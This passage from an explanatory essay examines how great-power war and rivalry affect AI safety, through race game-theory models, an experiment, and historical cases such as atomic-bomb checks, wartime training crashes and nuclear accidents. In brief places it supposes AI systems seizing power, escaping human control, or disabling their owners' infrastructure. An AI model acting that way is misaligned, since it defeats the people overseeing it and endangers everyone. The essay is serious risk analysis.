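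AI might instead improve very quickly once the shortage ended. Governments that had paid for new chip factories during the war could have more capacity than before, and several years of better algorithms to run on the new chips. Two recent enemies might also be close together in the race. Yadav and Reason warn that if China controlled TSMC and looked like a serious competitor, Western developers trying to outpace it would be more likely to have accidents.

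Any benefit also has to outweigh the war's other dangers. At the midpoints of Clare's ranges, a great-power war adds about 2.5 percentage points to the risk of existential catastrophe from new weapons. If McAleese is right that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one point, researchers would need two and a half extra years of work to offset that. A ten-month delay would be far too short, even if safety work continued as normal. A five-year delay could be enough, even if the war halved safety work for two years. The fourth view therefore depends on a shortage closer to Breckenfeld's decade than to 20 months.

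Even then, a war would be a terrible way to gain time. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American military restraint, argues that the harm from a great-power war would far outweigh the danger of losing Taiwan's chips, and wants Washington to ease tensions with Beijing. An agreement to buy fewer chips could slow AI just as much without killing anyone. The delay itself is also harmful by the person-affecting standard, because about 310 million people would die during a five-year delay at today's death rate.

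## How rivalry changes the choice of safety

Whether a war delayed or sped up AI, developers would still have to decide how careful to be. Tomasik, McAleese, and Rendall and colleagues expect hostility to make them less careful. Game theorists have built models to work out when that would happen. In most of these models, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

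### The race to the precipice

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then picks a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score finishes first, and the probability that its AI works equals the team's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.8 would have a one in five chance of causing a disaster.

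Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could exceed 1 for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave that case out.

Each team's capability ranges from 0 to *μ*, which measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If *μ* is 5, a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to only a fifth of the capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If *μ* is close to zero, taking risks decides the race and every team drops all its precautions.

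The choice of safety also depends on what the teams know. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, all *n* teams choose a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. A team that reduces its safety becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more rivals there are fewer of those cases, so the team loses less by reducing safety.

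If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so less capable teams take more risk. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. It can choose full safety if it is far ahead, but takes no precautions if it is level with its closest rival.

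This table applies the formulas to races in which *μ* is 1. It shows the chance of a disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts, but comparing them is still useful. More enmity always raises the risk, unless the risk is already zero. More teams usually raise it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams skimp on precautions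 and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

In this model, the risk is lowest when no team knows anything. Whether it is safer for teams to know about their rivals depends on the race. With two teams and enmity at 0.5, the table shows a lower risk under shared knowledge than under private knowledge. When *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1, shared knowledge raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

The number of teams matters here because a government at war might merge its companies. Merging five companies with an enmity of 0.5 into two national projects with an enmity of 1 would lower the risk from 60% to 50% if no team knows any team's capability, and would lower it slightly in the other two cases. This somewhat supports Tomasik's preference for a race between governments. In a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026),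 splitting an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed. However, Armstrong and colleagues assume that every pair of teams is equally hostile, which would not be true of two American companies and a Chinese one.

### A simpler race between two teams

This example simplifies their model and is not in their paper. Two equally capable teams each choose a safety level, *s*. If they choose the same level, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that chooses less safety than its rival raises its chance of winning by *k* times the difference in *s*, so *k* measures how much reducing safety helps a team win.

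Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *kε*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so it gains *kεes*. It would have won anyway half the time, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which costs it *ε*/2. Neither team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, which happens when:

*s* = 1/(2*ke*)

If this is greater than 1, both teams choose full safety. The formula matches the two-team case in which nobody knows any team's capability, with *k* equal to 1/*μ*. The table shows the resulting chance of a disaster.

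| Enmity | Shortcuts help little (*k* = 0.5) | Shortcuts help more (*k* = 1) | Shortcuts help a lot (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 75% |

When *k* is 1, an enmity of 0.5 still gives full safety, but an enmity of 1 halves it. Hostility has no effect on safety below a threshold but greatly reduces it above that point. Better relations would therefore do little to improve safety between two countries already below the threshold. They would also have no effect when shortcuts barely help, because even bitter enemies would have no reason to take them.

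### How a war could change the choice

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two reasons why enmity might be high. The states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would be dangerous. A great-power war would probably strengthen both reasons. Casualties and propaganda would deepen the states' hatred of each other, and an enemy with superior AI could use it immediately.

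But war does not raise enmity between every pair of states. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Two great powers that fought on the same side might trust each other more than before. Enmity could also fall if each side were sure its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, since losing the AI race would then be less likely to lead to conquest.

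Shortcuts on safety would help more if the war left the two sides about equal in AI, as the loss of Taiwan's chips might, or if having a system a few weeks earlier could decide the fighting. They would also help more if the armed forces were short of engineers, because testing a system would take engineers away from improving it.

But a war could also make shortcuts less useful. If bombing destroyed most of one side's data centres, skipping tests would not help that side catch up, and the other side would have time to be careful. If both sides were waiting for new chips, a developer could test its existing systems in the meantime with little delay, unless the tests themselves needed many chips.

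Safety in the two-team example depends only on the value of shortcuts (*k*) multiplied by enmity (*e*). A war that doubled enmity but halved the value of shortcuts would leave safety unchanged. If both doubled from *k* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk would rise from zero to 75%.

### Whether rivals should know each other's progress

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so better performance only improves a state's chances, and they call the strength of this link "decisiveness". Risk generally rises with decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, a weak state can win through a lucky discovery, so states have little reason to give up safety for a small improvement in performance.

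Luck also changes the result about shared knowledge. Two states that can see each other's capabilities compete less when they are far apart, but both cut safety sharply when they are close. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety helps little even in a close race, so shared knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge does. Shared knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness is high. In an example with enmity at 0.9, the change comes at a decisiveness of about 6, where a state that gives up a tenth of full safety raises its chance of beating an equal from 50% to about 65%.

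Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states see a race as more decisive when they are confident about how the research will go. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American government could accurately forecast how long the remaining work would take. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and they warned against hype. Some forecasts now put it much sooner, so governments may think the AI race is more decisive. In that case, wartime secrecy might make developers more careful by hiding how close the race is.

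Two Cold War cases illustrate how knowing a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, hoping the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet figures might have prevented that race. In 1957, however, the launch of Sputnik showed Americans a real and narrow Soviet lead, which made them hurry. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. They also show countries speeding up, which is not quite the same as taking fewer precautions.

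A developer that loses the race may still cause a disaster during its tests. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this in their model, both states choose less safety, because each controls a smaller share of the total danger. Allowing for it halves the safety each state chooses if neither knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both contribute equally to the danger. This matters for AI because developers run and release many systems before anyone can be said to have won.

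The type of government may matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, since democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's carelessness.

The country that is behind in a race can be the more dangerous one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race in which states keep learning and can wait until they understand a technology better. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners on safety in the hope of winning. The shared risk then falls if it catches up. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, it waits. China is hostile enough and close enough behind that it could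 fit the first case. In that case, a wider American lead would make the race safer only if it was wide enough for China to stop trying to overtake.

### Whether a bigger disaster deters anyone

Tan (2026; first appeared December 2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that governments would not become more careful if the possible disaster were worse. In his model, two players can each launch an AGI, which has the same chance of going wrong whoever launches it. The winner takes almost everything, and a disaster hurts both players equally.

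Suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of working, is worth 50 to whoever launches it first, and costs 10 to launch. If it fails, the disaster costs each player 200. Launching first is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10, which is −10. If the rival launches first, the player gets none of the prize but still faces the danger, so its expected payoff is −40. The player therefore prefers to launch, although both players would be better off if nobody did. If the disaster cost 400, the payoffs would be −50 and −80. Launching first would still be better by 30, because the player's expected loss from a disaster is the same whoever launches.

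With these figures, a player launches first whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but can expect to gain from launching only if it is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". Doubling the harm from the disaster raises the upper limit to 112.5 but leaves the lower limit unchanged, so players are no less willing to launch. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so it has a stronger reason to hold back when war would be more destructive.

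The result depends on the assumption that the rival will launch anyway. If the rival only might launch, and nothing happens if it doesn't, holding back is more attractive. In the example above, launching is then better only if the rival's chance of launching exceeds 25%. If the loss from disaster is 400, the chance must exceed 62.5%, so a larger disaster does deter launching. This is close to a 2025 RAND model that Tan describes, in which restraint is stable if the loss from misalignment is larger than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the RAND model covers the decision before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way. A war would make his assumption more plausible, because governments at war tend to expect the worst of each other.

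The danger grows when each side thinks its rival's AGI is more likely to fail than its own. Suppose each side gives its own AGI an 80% chance of working and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, a rival's launch is worth −60. Launching first would be worth −50 even if the AGI itself were worth nothing, so each side would still launch. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. Wartime propaganda about a reckless enemy could therefore make frightened leaders hurry.

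Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading system advances beyond what is safe, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low, but only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, much as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

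The two papers differ because they give the players different choices. Tan's player can only decide whether to launch before a rival that will launch anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down, watch each other and speed up again, and a leader that pauses reduces the danger to both. Governments in a stable rivalry might have these options, but governments at war would find it harder to watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy may therefore help by hiding a close race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests, but also prevent the two sides from slowing down together.

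Fudenberg and Koh's formulas also suggest that stronger competition can make restraint possible at a lower level of risk. Let *α* be how much a firm gains from its own progress, *β* how much it loses from its rival's, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. Restraint becomes possible when the risk passes (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the threshold is 0.5. If the risk stays the same however far AI gets ahead of safety, raising *β* to 1.5 lowers the threshold to 0.25, because each firm now gains less when both advance. But racing stays stable until the risk passes (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 1 in both cases, so the firms could still end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China, but the firms in their model care only about profits, while governments may want to see an enemy lose even when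 they gain nothing from it.

### If safety makes AI more useful

Hostility reduces safety in the Armstrong model partly because safety slows a team down. A reader objected in a LessWrong discussion listed under *ai arms race* that teams might need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that competition need not reduce safety, since reliable systems have benefits of their own.

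To include this in the two-team example, let *b* be how much safety improves a team's chance of winning by making its system more reliable. The choice of safety then becomes 1/(2(*k* − *b*)*e*). With *k* at 1 and enmity at its maximum, the risk is 50% if safety has no such benefit, 33% if the benefit offsets a quarter of the competitive disadvantage safety creates, and zero if it offsets half. If it offsets the whole disadvantage, enmity no longer affects the risk.

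How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of safety. An army would pay for a system that follows orders and recognises targets correctly. It has less reason to pay for a test that might show whether the system would seize power once it was much more capable, because the system would perform just as well without the test in the meantime. Competitors in a race may therefore have the least incentive to do the most important safety work.

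Safer technology can also lead states to take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when rivals are avoiding the riskiest versions of a technology, they may start using those versions if they become safer, which can cancel out some or all of the gain in safety. For example, a government that had refused to connect an AI to its weapons might do so once the AI was less likely to fail.

### If leaders don't see the danger

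*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a race in which governments' goals do not include safety. Each country's sense of security is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", *ψ*. If alignment slows the growth of capability, both countries cut alignment to the lowest level they can. In the paper's account, they do this because the risk of being dominated is immediate, while the risk from misalignment lies in the future.

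In this model, a country would cut alignment even if its rivalry coefficient, *ψ*, were zero and it did not care about its rival at all. Cutting alignment raises the country's own capability by the same amount whatever the value of *ψ*, and the formula gives no value to avoiding a disaster. The model is therefore better as a description of leaders who ignore the danger than as evidence that hostility makes them accept it.

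Leaders who see only part of the danger can be almost as reckless. Both governments in the two-team example might believe that each missing precaution carries only a fraction of its true risk. With *k* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, they choose full safety if they see the whole danger, run a true 25% chance of disaster if they see 80% of it, and take no precautions if they see half. With enmity at 0.25, they could see only half the danger and still choose full safety. Lower enmity therefore leaves more room to underestimate the danger, even when it would make no difference to leaders who saw all of it.

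### If leaders fear disaster more than defeat

Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is relative to a disaster, so it falls if leaders come to fear the disaster more. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a loss of control is worth −*C*. The choice of safety in the two-team example is then (1 + *C*)/(2*k*). With *k* at 1, if leaders think losing control is no worse than losing the race, *C* is 0 and they choose a safety level of one half. If they think the drop from defeat to loss of control is as large as the drop from victory to defeat, *C* is 1 and they choose full safety. If shortcuts help twice as much, so that *k* is 2, *C* has to be 3 for them to choose full safety.

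*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar premise to argue that countries might accept a moratorium out of self-interest. Officials who thought "Better dead than Red" would be at the other extreme, with an enmity of 1 or more. Hostility between two countries can matter less than what their leaders believe about AI. If a war convinced leaders that defeat meant the end of their nation, and an AI disaster still seemed speculative, enmity would be high even if they had once worried about alignment.

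This fear leads a government to take precautions only when they reduce the danger it faces. In Tan's model they don't, because a rival is about to launch an equally dangerous system.

The danger may also fall mainly on the careless side. An AI that disabled its owner's power grid and army, for example, might leave the enemy better off. Each side then has a reason to be careful and let the other make the mistake. In the two-team example, with *k* and *e* both at 1, if surviving a rival's disaster is worth half as much as winning, the chosen safety level rises from one half to two thirds and the risk falls from 50% to 33%.

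*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of this kind, in which developers who ignore safety bear the risk themselves. If ignoring safety makes them 1.5 times as fast, the group does better with safe development once the risk passes about 33%. But early in the race, careless developers keep their advantage until the risk reaches about 78%, so only a risk far above the 33% threshold deters them. A superintelligence that escaped human control would probably harm the enemy too, so models in which a disaster harms every side fit that case better.

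### How people behave in an experimental race

All these models assume that the players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually choose, with 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if that player won or tied. The highest possible risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

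People did not choose safety significantly more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. They were more likely to play unsafely after their rival had done so, and when they were behind. Winners had played unsafely more often, on average, than losers. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test the effects of the rival's moves and of falling behind, so another experiment should check them.

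The players had no particular reason to hate each other, and an unsafe move endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment does not test the effect of enmity or of a shared disaster. It does suggest that a country might take more risks because it is losing or sees its rival taking them, even if its leaders have heard how large the danger is.

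## What happened to safety in past wars and under pressure today

The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment risked a setback in a game. In past wars, people made similar choices with lives at stake, and some knew that a mistake could destroy their own side along with the enemy.

### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, American physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer were studying whether an atomic bomb could set off a much larger fusion bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that either bomb would produce more intense heat than Earth had ever seen. That heat might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that could spread around the world, so a single test by either side in the war might kill everyone.

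Ord (2022) explains in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that not all of the group took the possibility of a runaway reaction seriously, but Oppenheimer did, and he told his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. The physicists immediately did more calculations, which convinced them, including Teller, that such a reaction could not happen. It had seemed possible only because Teller had made very cautious assumptions. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Compton had treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate place to work.

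Compton may never have set a numerical limit on the risk he would accept, although some later accounts give one. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure from the same interview as one in three million, nine times smaller. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all. Nautilus reports that Oppenheimer seems to have stopped worrying fairly quickly.

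There is little sign that the war cut short the check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Physicists did the first calculations in 1942, three years before the first test, and Teller and Emil Konopinski apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. The best-known report, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, after the United States had exploded several atomic bombs. They assumed the worst wherever they were unsure, and still found that the heated air would lose energy faster than it gained it. They admitted that the reaction might spread in some less simple way and called for further work. It was 1979 before two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out the danger under any circumstances.

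The war did make the check less reliable. Wartime secrecy kept outside scientists from reviewing it, and the people doing the calculations had a reason to want a reassuring answer, since the bomb would help their country. Ord suggests that Compton could have asked a second team to study the problem independently and a "red team" to make the best case for stopping.

Ord doubts that the calculations were good enough, because American bomb designers later made a serious mistake on a similar problem. In 1954 they predicted a five-megaton explosion from a fusion bomb called Castle Bravo, assuming that the lithium-7 in its fuel would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the form of lithium they were relying on, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. They had spent much longer on this calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion by then.

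A limit of three in a million means little if the calculation may be wrong. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a serious mistake in 1942, and one chance in a thousand that such a mistake hid a real danger. The risk would then have been ten in a million, more than three times the limit Buck reported.

This case is some evidence that people will be careful with a technology that could kill them too. In the race models' terms, Compton's enmity was below 1 in the middle of a total war, because he would have preferred defeat to a disaster for everyone. But he never had to act on that preference. The check took a few physicists a short time, and its result allowed the project to continue. An AI developer whose system failed its tests would have a much harder choice, because being careful would mean stopping while its rival carried on.

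The Americans also misjudged their rival. Ord thinks it was reasonable for them to race against Germany given what they knew, but the German project never came close to a working bomb. Signs of the American project slightly sped up the German one. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that this displeased Hitler. However, Hitler already saw little benefit in the research, so his case does not show that fear of a disaster would stop a dictator who wanted the weapon.

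### Crashes in wartime training

American flight training had a much worse record. Mireles (2024), in *Fatal Army Air Forces Aviation Accidents in the United States, 1941-1945*, counts more than 15,530 deaths in accidents inside the country. The Army Air Forces lost more than 7,100 aircraft in these accidents, compared with about 4,500 in combat against Japan.

RealClearHistory's *Sobering Stats* (2019) blames inexperienced pilots and hurried production. Companies that had never built aircraft or aircraft engines won huge contracts because they had large factories. The Army put many planes into service without proper testing and often had no time to correct known flaws. Crews had to keep flying the B-24 bomber, which they called the "flying coffin". According to the aviation writer Tillman (2011), commanders also needed the B-29, the most advanced bomber of the war, too urgently to ground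 it. The first B-29 unit was supposed to use pilots with 400 hours' experience in multi-engine aircraft, but there weren't enough of them.

The table compares accidents inside the United States in 1941, when the country was at peace until December, with those in 1944.

| | 1941 | 1944 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1,304 | 20,883 | 16 times |
| Aircraft wrecked | 228 | 5,387 | 24 times |
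| Deaths | 199 | 5,616 | 28 times |
| Deaths per 100 accidents | 15 | 27 | 1.8 times |

These totals rose so much largely because the Army was training far more people. Fewer than 1,000 pilots finished basic flight training in 1939, compared with about 165,000 in 1943. The risk to each student rose much less. A wartime column in TIME's *Army & Navy* section reported that 13 of every 1,000 student pilots had died in training before the war and 20 of every 1,000 since it began, an increase of about half.

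Another, more positive column in TIME's *Army & Navy* section reported that the Army had slightly fewer accidents per hour flown in the first eight months of 1942 than its average for 1930 to 1940, and only slightly more deaths. But flying had become much safer during the 1930s, with accidents falling from 144 per 100,000 hours in 1930 to 51 in 1940, according to RealClearHistory. If the Army in 1942 was only about as safe as its 1930 to 1940 average, it had lost some of that progress.

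The accident rate also depended on the aircraft. By Tillman's figures, the B-17, B-24 and B-29 had 30 to 40 accidents per 100,000 hours, below the Army's overall rate in 1940, while the P-39 fighter had 245. War therefore did not make every kind of flying more dangerous, but it exposed many more people to the danger and probably raised each person's risk moderately.

Commanders had a defensible reason to accept these deaths. RealClearHistory estimates that the Second World War killed about 27,000 people a day, so the training accidents killed about as many people as half a day of war. Hurried training saved more lives than the accidents took if it shortened the war by even one day.

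That argument works only when an accident kills a few people and everyone else can learn from it. If a superintelligence escapes human control, there may be no second attempt. The training accidents mostly killed young airmen, not the generals who set the pace. A disaster with superintelligence would probably kill the leaders too, and that risk might make them more careful than wartime commanders were.

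### Nuclear accidents and the devices that prevented worse

During the Cold War, the United States kept some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Most American aircraft accidents involving nuclear weapons happened on these alert flights or while crews were moving weapons and planes between bases. Two crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, scattered radioactive material over a wide area. Rivalry added to the danger in these cases, because the United States flew the alerts for fear of a Soviet attack.

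None of the American accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion, although in some the conventional explosives inside the weapons went off. Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, finds that no nuclear warhead has detonated by accident anywhere, despite close calls.

Careful design helped prevent accidental nuclear explosions, but luck may have helped too. The American government has published accounts of at least 27 accidents involving nuclear weapons. If each had carried a 5% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of no explosion in all 27 would still have been about one in four. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high risk per accident, but weak evidence that the risk was tiny.

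Rivalry also gave governments a reason to make their weapons safer. A commander wants a warhead to explode when he orders it to and at no other time. Permissive action links, the locks that the United States told the Soviet Union about, helped with the second requirement by guarding against a rogue officer or a thief, whom a government would fear even without a foreign enemy.

But the same rivalry increased the world's stock of warheads more than 200-fold between 1950 and 1986. If every warhead carried the same small risk of an accident each year, designers would have had to cut that risk by the same factor to keep the total risk from growing. Similarly, a government might make each of its military AI systems more reliable but deploy so many that the chance of a serious accident still rose.

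This case is also a limited guide to superintelligence. An accidental explosion would have been terrible for the country where it happened, but a warhead cannot copy itself or resist the people trying to secure it. Warhead locks may therefore be a poor model for controlling a system that can make plans.

### Armed forces cut corners in peacetime too

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argues in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that the American armed forces will sometimes lose control of the technology they create. The paper, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draws on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and computers. Danzig accepts the military's reasons for seeking superiority over every rival, but objects that better weapons, even if they deter attacks, do not prevent accidents. He adds that rivals soon acquire similar weapons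 and may have lower safety standards and less money for precautions.

Danzig therefore expects accidents to become more likely as the United States gets closer to superiority. This counts against the view that a wide lead makes AI safer, unless the leader uses its lead to slow down. He also thinks that requiring a person to approve what a machine does, known as keeping "humans in the loop", offers little protection and will offer less over time. He says nobody can estimate these risks reliably, though, so we can use his argument to predict that they will rise, but not by how much.

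Paul Scharre, who works at the same think tank, gives peacetime examples in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He notes that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all service member deaths in that period. Armed forces regard some training deaths as tragic but unavoidable, and he thinks this may make them more willing to deploy AI that is not fully reliable.

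His best example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. One danger was vortex ring state, an airflow pattern that can make a rotor lose lift. The programme planned 103 tests of it but ran only 33 because it was behind schedule. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

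In 2000 the United States had no rival of similar strength, but budgets and schedules still led people to skip tests. Ending great-power rivalry would therefore not remove all the pressure on safety. A slow bureaucracy does not guarantee careful work either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before its first test flight.

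Some military organisations were much safer than others under the same Cold War rivalry. Scharre writes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes studies that found excellent safety records on American submarines and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Researchers in this tradition attribute such records to deferring to experts, learning from failures and letting lower-ranking people take charge when the situation requires it.

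The organisation building an AI system could therefore matter as much as the state of world politics. But war can damage a good organisation by making it grow too fast, as happened when the B-29 unit ran short of experienced pilots. Submarine crews also get years to master the same equipment, while AI developers replace their systems much more often and so have less time to learn how each one fails.

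### Is there an AI arms race?

In the same article, Scharre argues that "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which limits the term to rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast. Such spending normally grows by 4% or 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10% and sometimes by 20% or 25%. By one estimate, the American military spent $5 billion on AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Private companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons.

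Scharre's argument is better evidence about AI weapons in 2020 than about the contest to build AGI in 2026. His figures are six years old, and one year's spending cannot show how fast it was growing. A definition based on military budgets could also miss the competition that matters most for superintelligence, since private companies build the leading systems.

He prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself look like threats to another, which responds in kind. In the First World War, Germany developed poison gas partly because it feared that France was doing so. Both armies suffered from the gas, and neither gained much from it. This can happen whenever each side believes the other is about to deploy something dangerous, even without abnormal growth in spending.

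Scharre fears that talk of a race could lead armed forces to deploy AI before testing it properly, and he thinks the risk could be especially high in wartime. Armed forces want weapons they can trust, but when he was writing, they did not know how to test AI well enough. He quotes a 2019 RAND Corporation study that found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

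Scharre also criticises American defence leaders who describe safety and ethics as a burden that their adversaries do not carry. An official American commission on AI predicted that Russia and China would probably test their systems less carefully. That may be true, but in the race models a country that expects its rival to be careless has a reason to become less careful itself. Scharre would rather Washington showed its rivals that it takes testing seriously, for example by spending visibly on it, because they are more likely to believe a costly signal than a speech.

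### China as a reason to loosen AI rules

By 2025, officials and companies were openly using competition with China as an argument against regulating AI. The law professor Gilad Abiri collects examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind them, that a country must give up safety rules to win the race.

In January 2025 President Trump issued an order on AI and, in Abiri's account, dismissed safeguards as threats to American technological leadership. In March, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would settle a global competition. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to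 China.

These statements show that rivalry has become a common argument against safety rules, but that argument does not always prevail. Congress did not enact the ten-year ban. Amodei also worries about China, yet he supports a testing law, and his company limited the release of Mythos Preview.

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules would fail even as a way to beat China. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he expects any lead gained by skipping precautions to disappear quickly, while the danger remains. Test scores measure the lead only roughly, but if a rival can catch up that fast, a government gains less by sacrificing safety for speed.

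He also argues that rules don't slow companies down much. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty, and some companies say that good oversight makes their work more efficient. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, which seems to have had only small effects on competitiveness. That research is more useful for judging permanent rules that every company can plan for than for judging a rule that might force a developer to hold back its best model for months.

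### Rivalry or profit?

It is hard to tell how much of this pressure comes from China, because AI companies would have a financial reason to oppose many rules even if China had no AI industry. In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive had said the company might leave the European Union if the EU's regulations were too strict. That dispute was about a market where OpenAI wanted to sell its products. Two years later the company was warning Washington about the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI may have become more worried about China, or it may have found an argument that was more persuasive in Washington.

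Politicians also mix the two reasons. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", which would be a reason to avoid such regulation even without rival powers. In the same speech he warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services. The speech doesn't show which concern did more to shape the policy.

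Other industries have cut corners without any foreign enemy. Scharre suggests that competition between companies may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and with autopilot technology on airliners.

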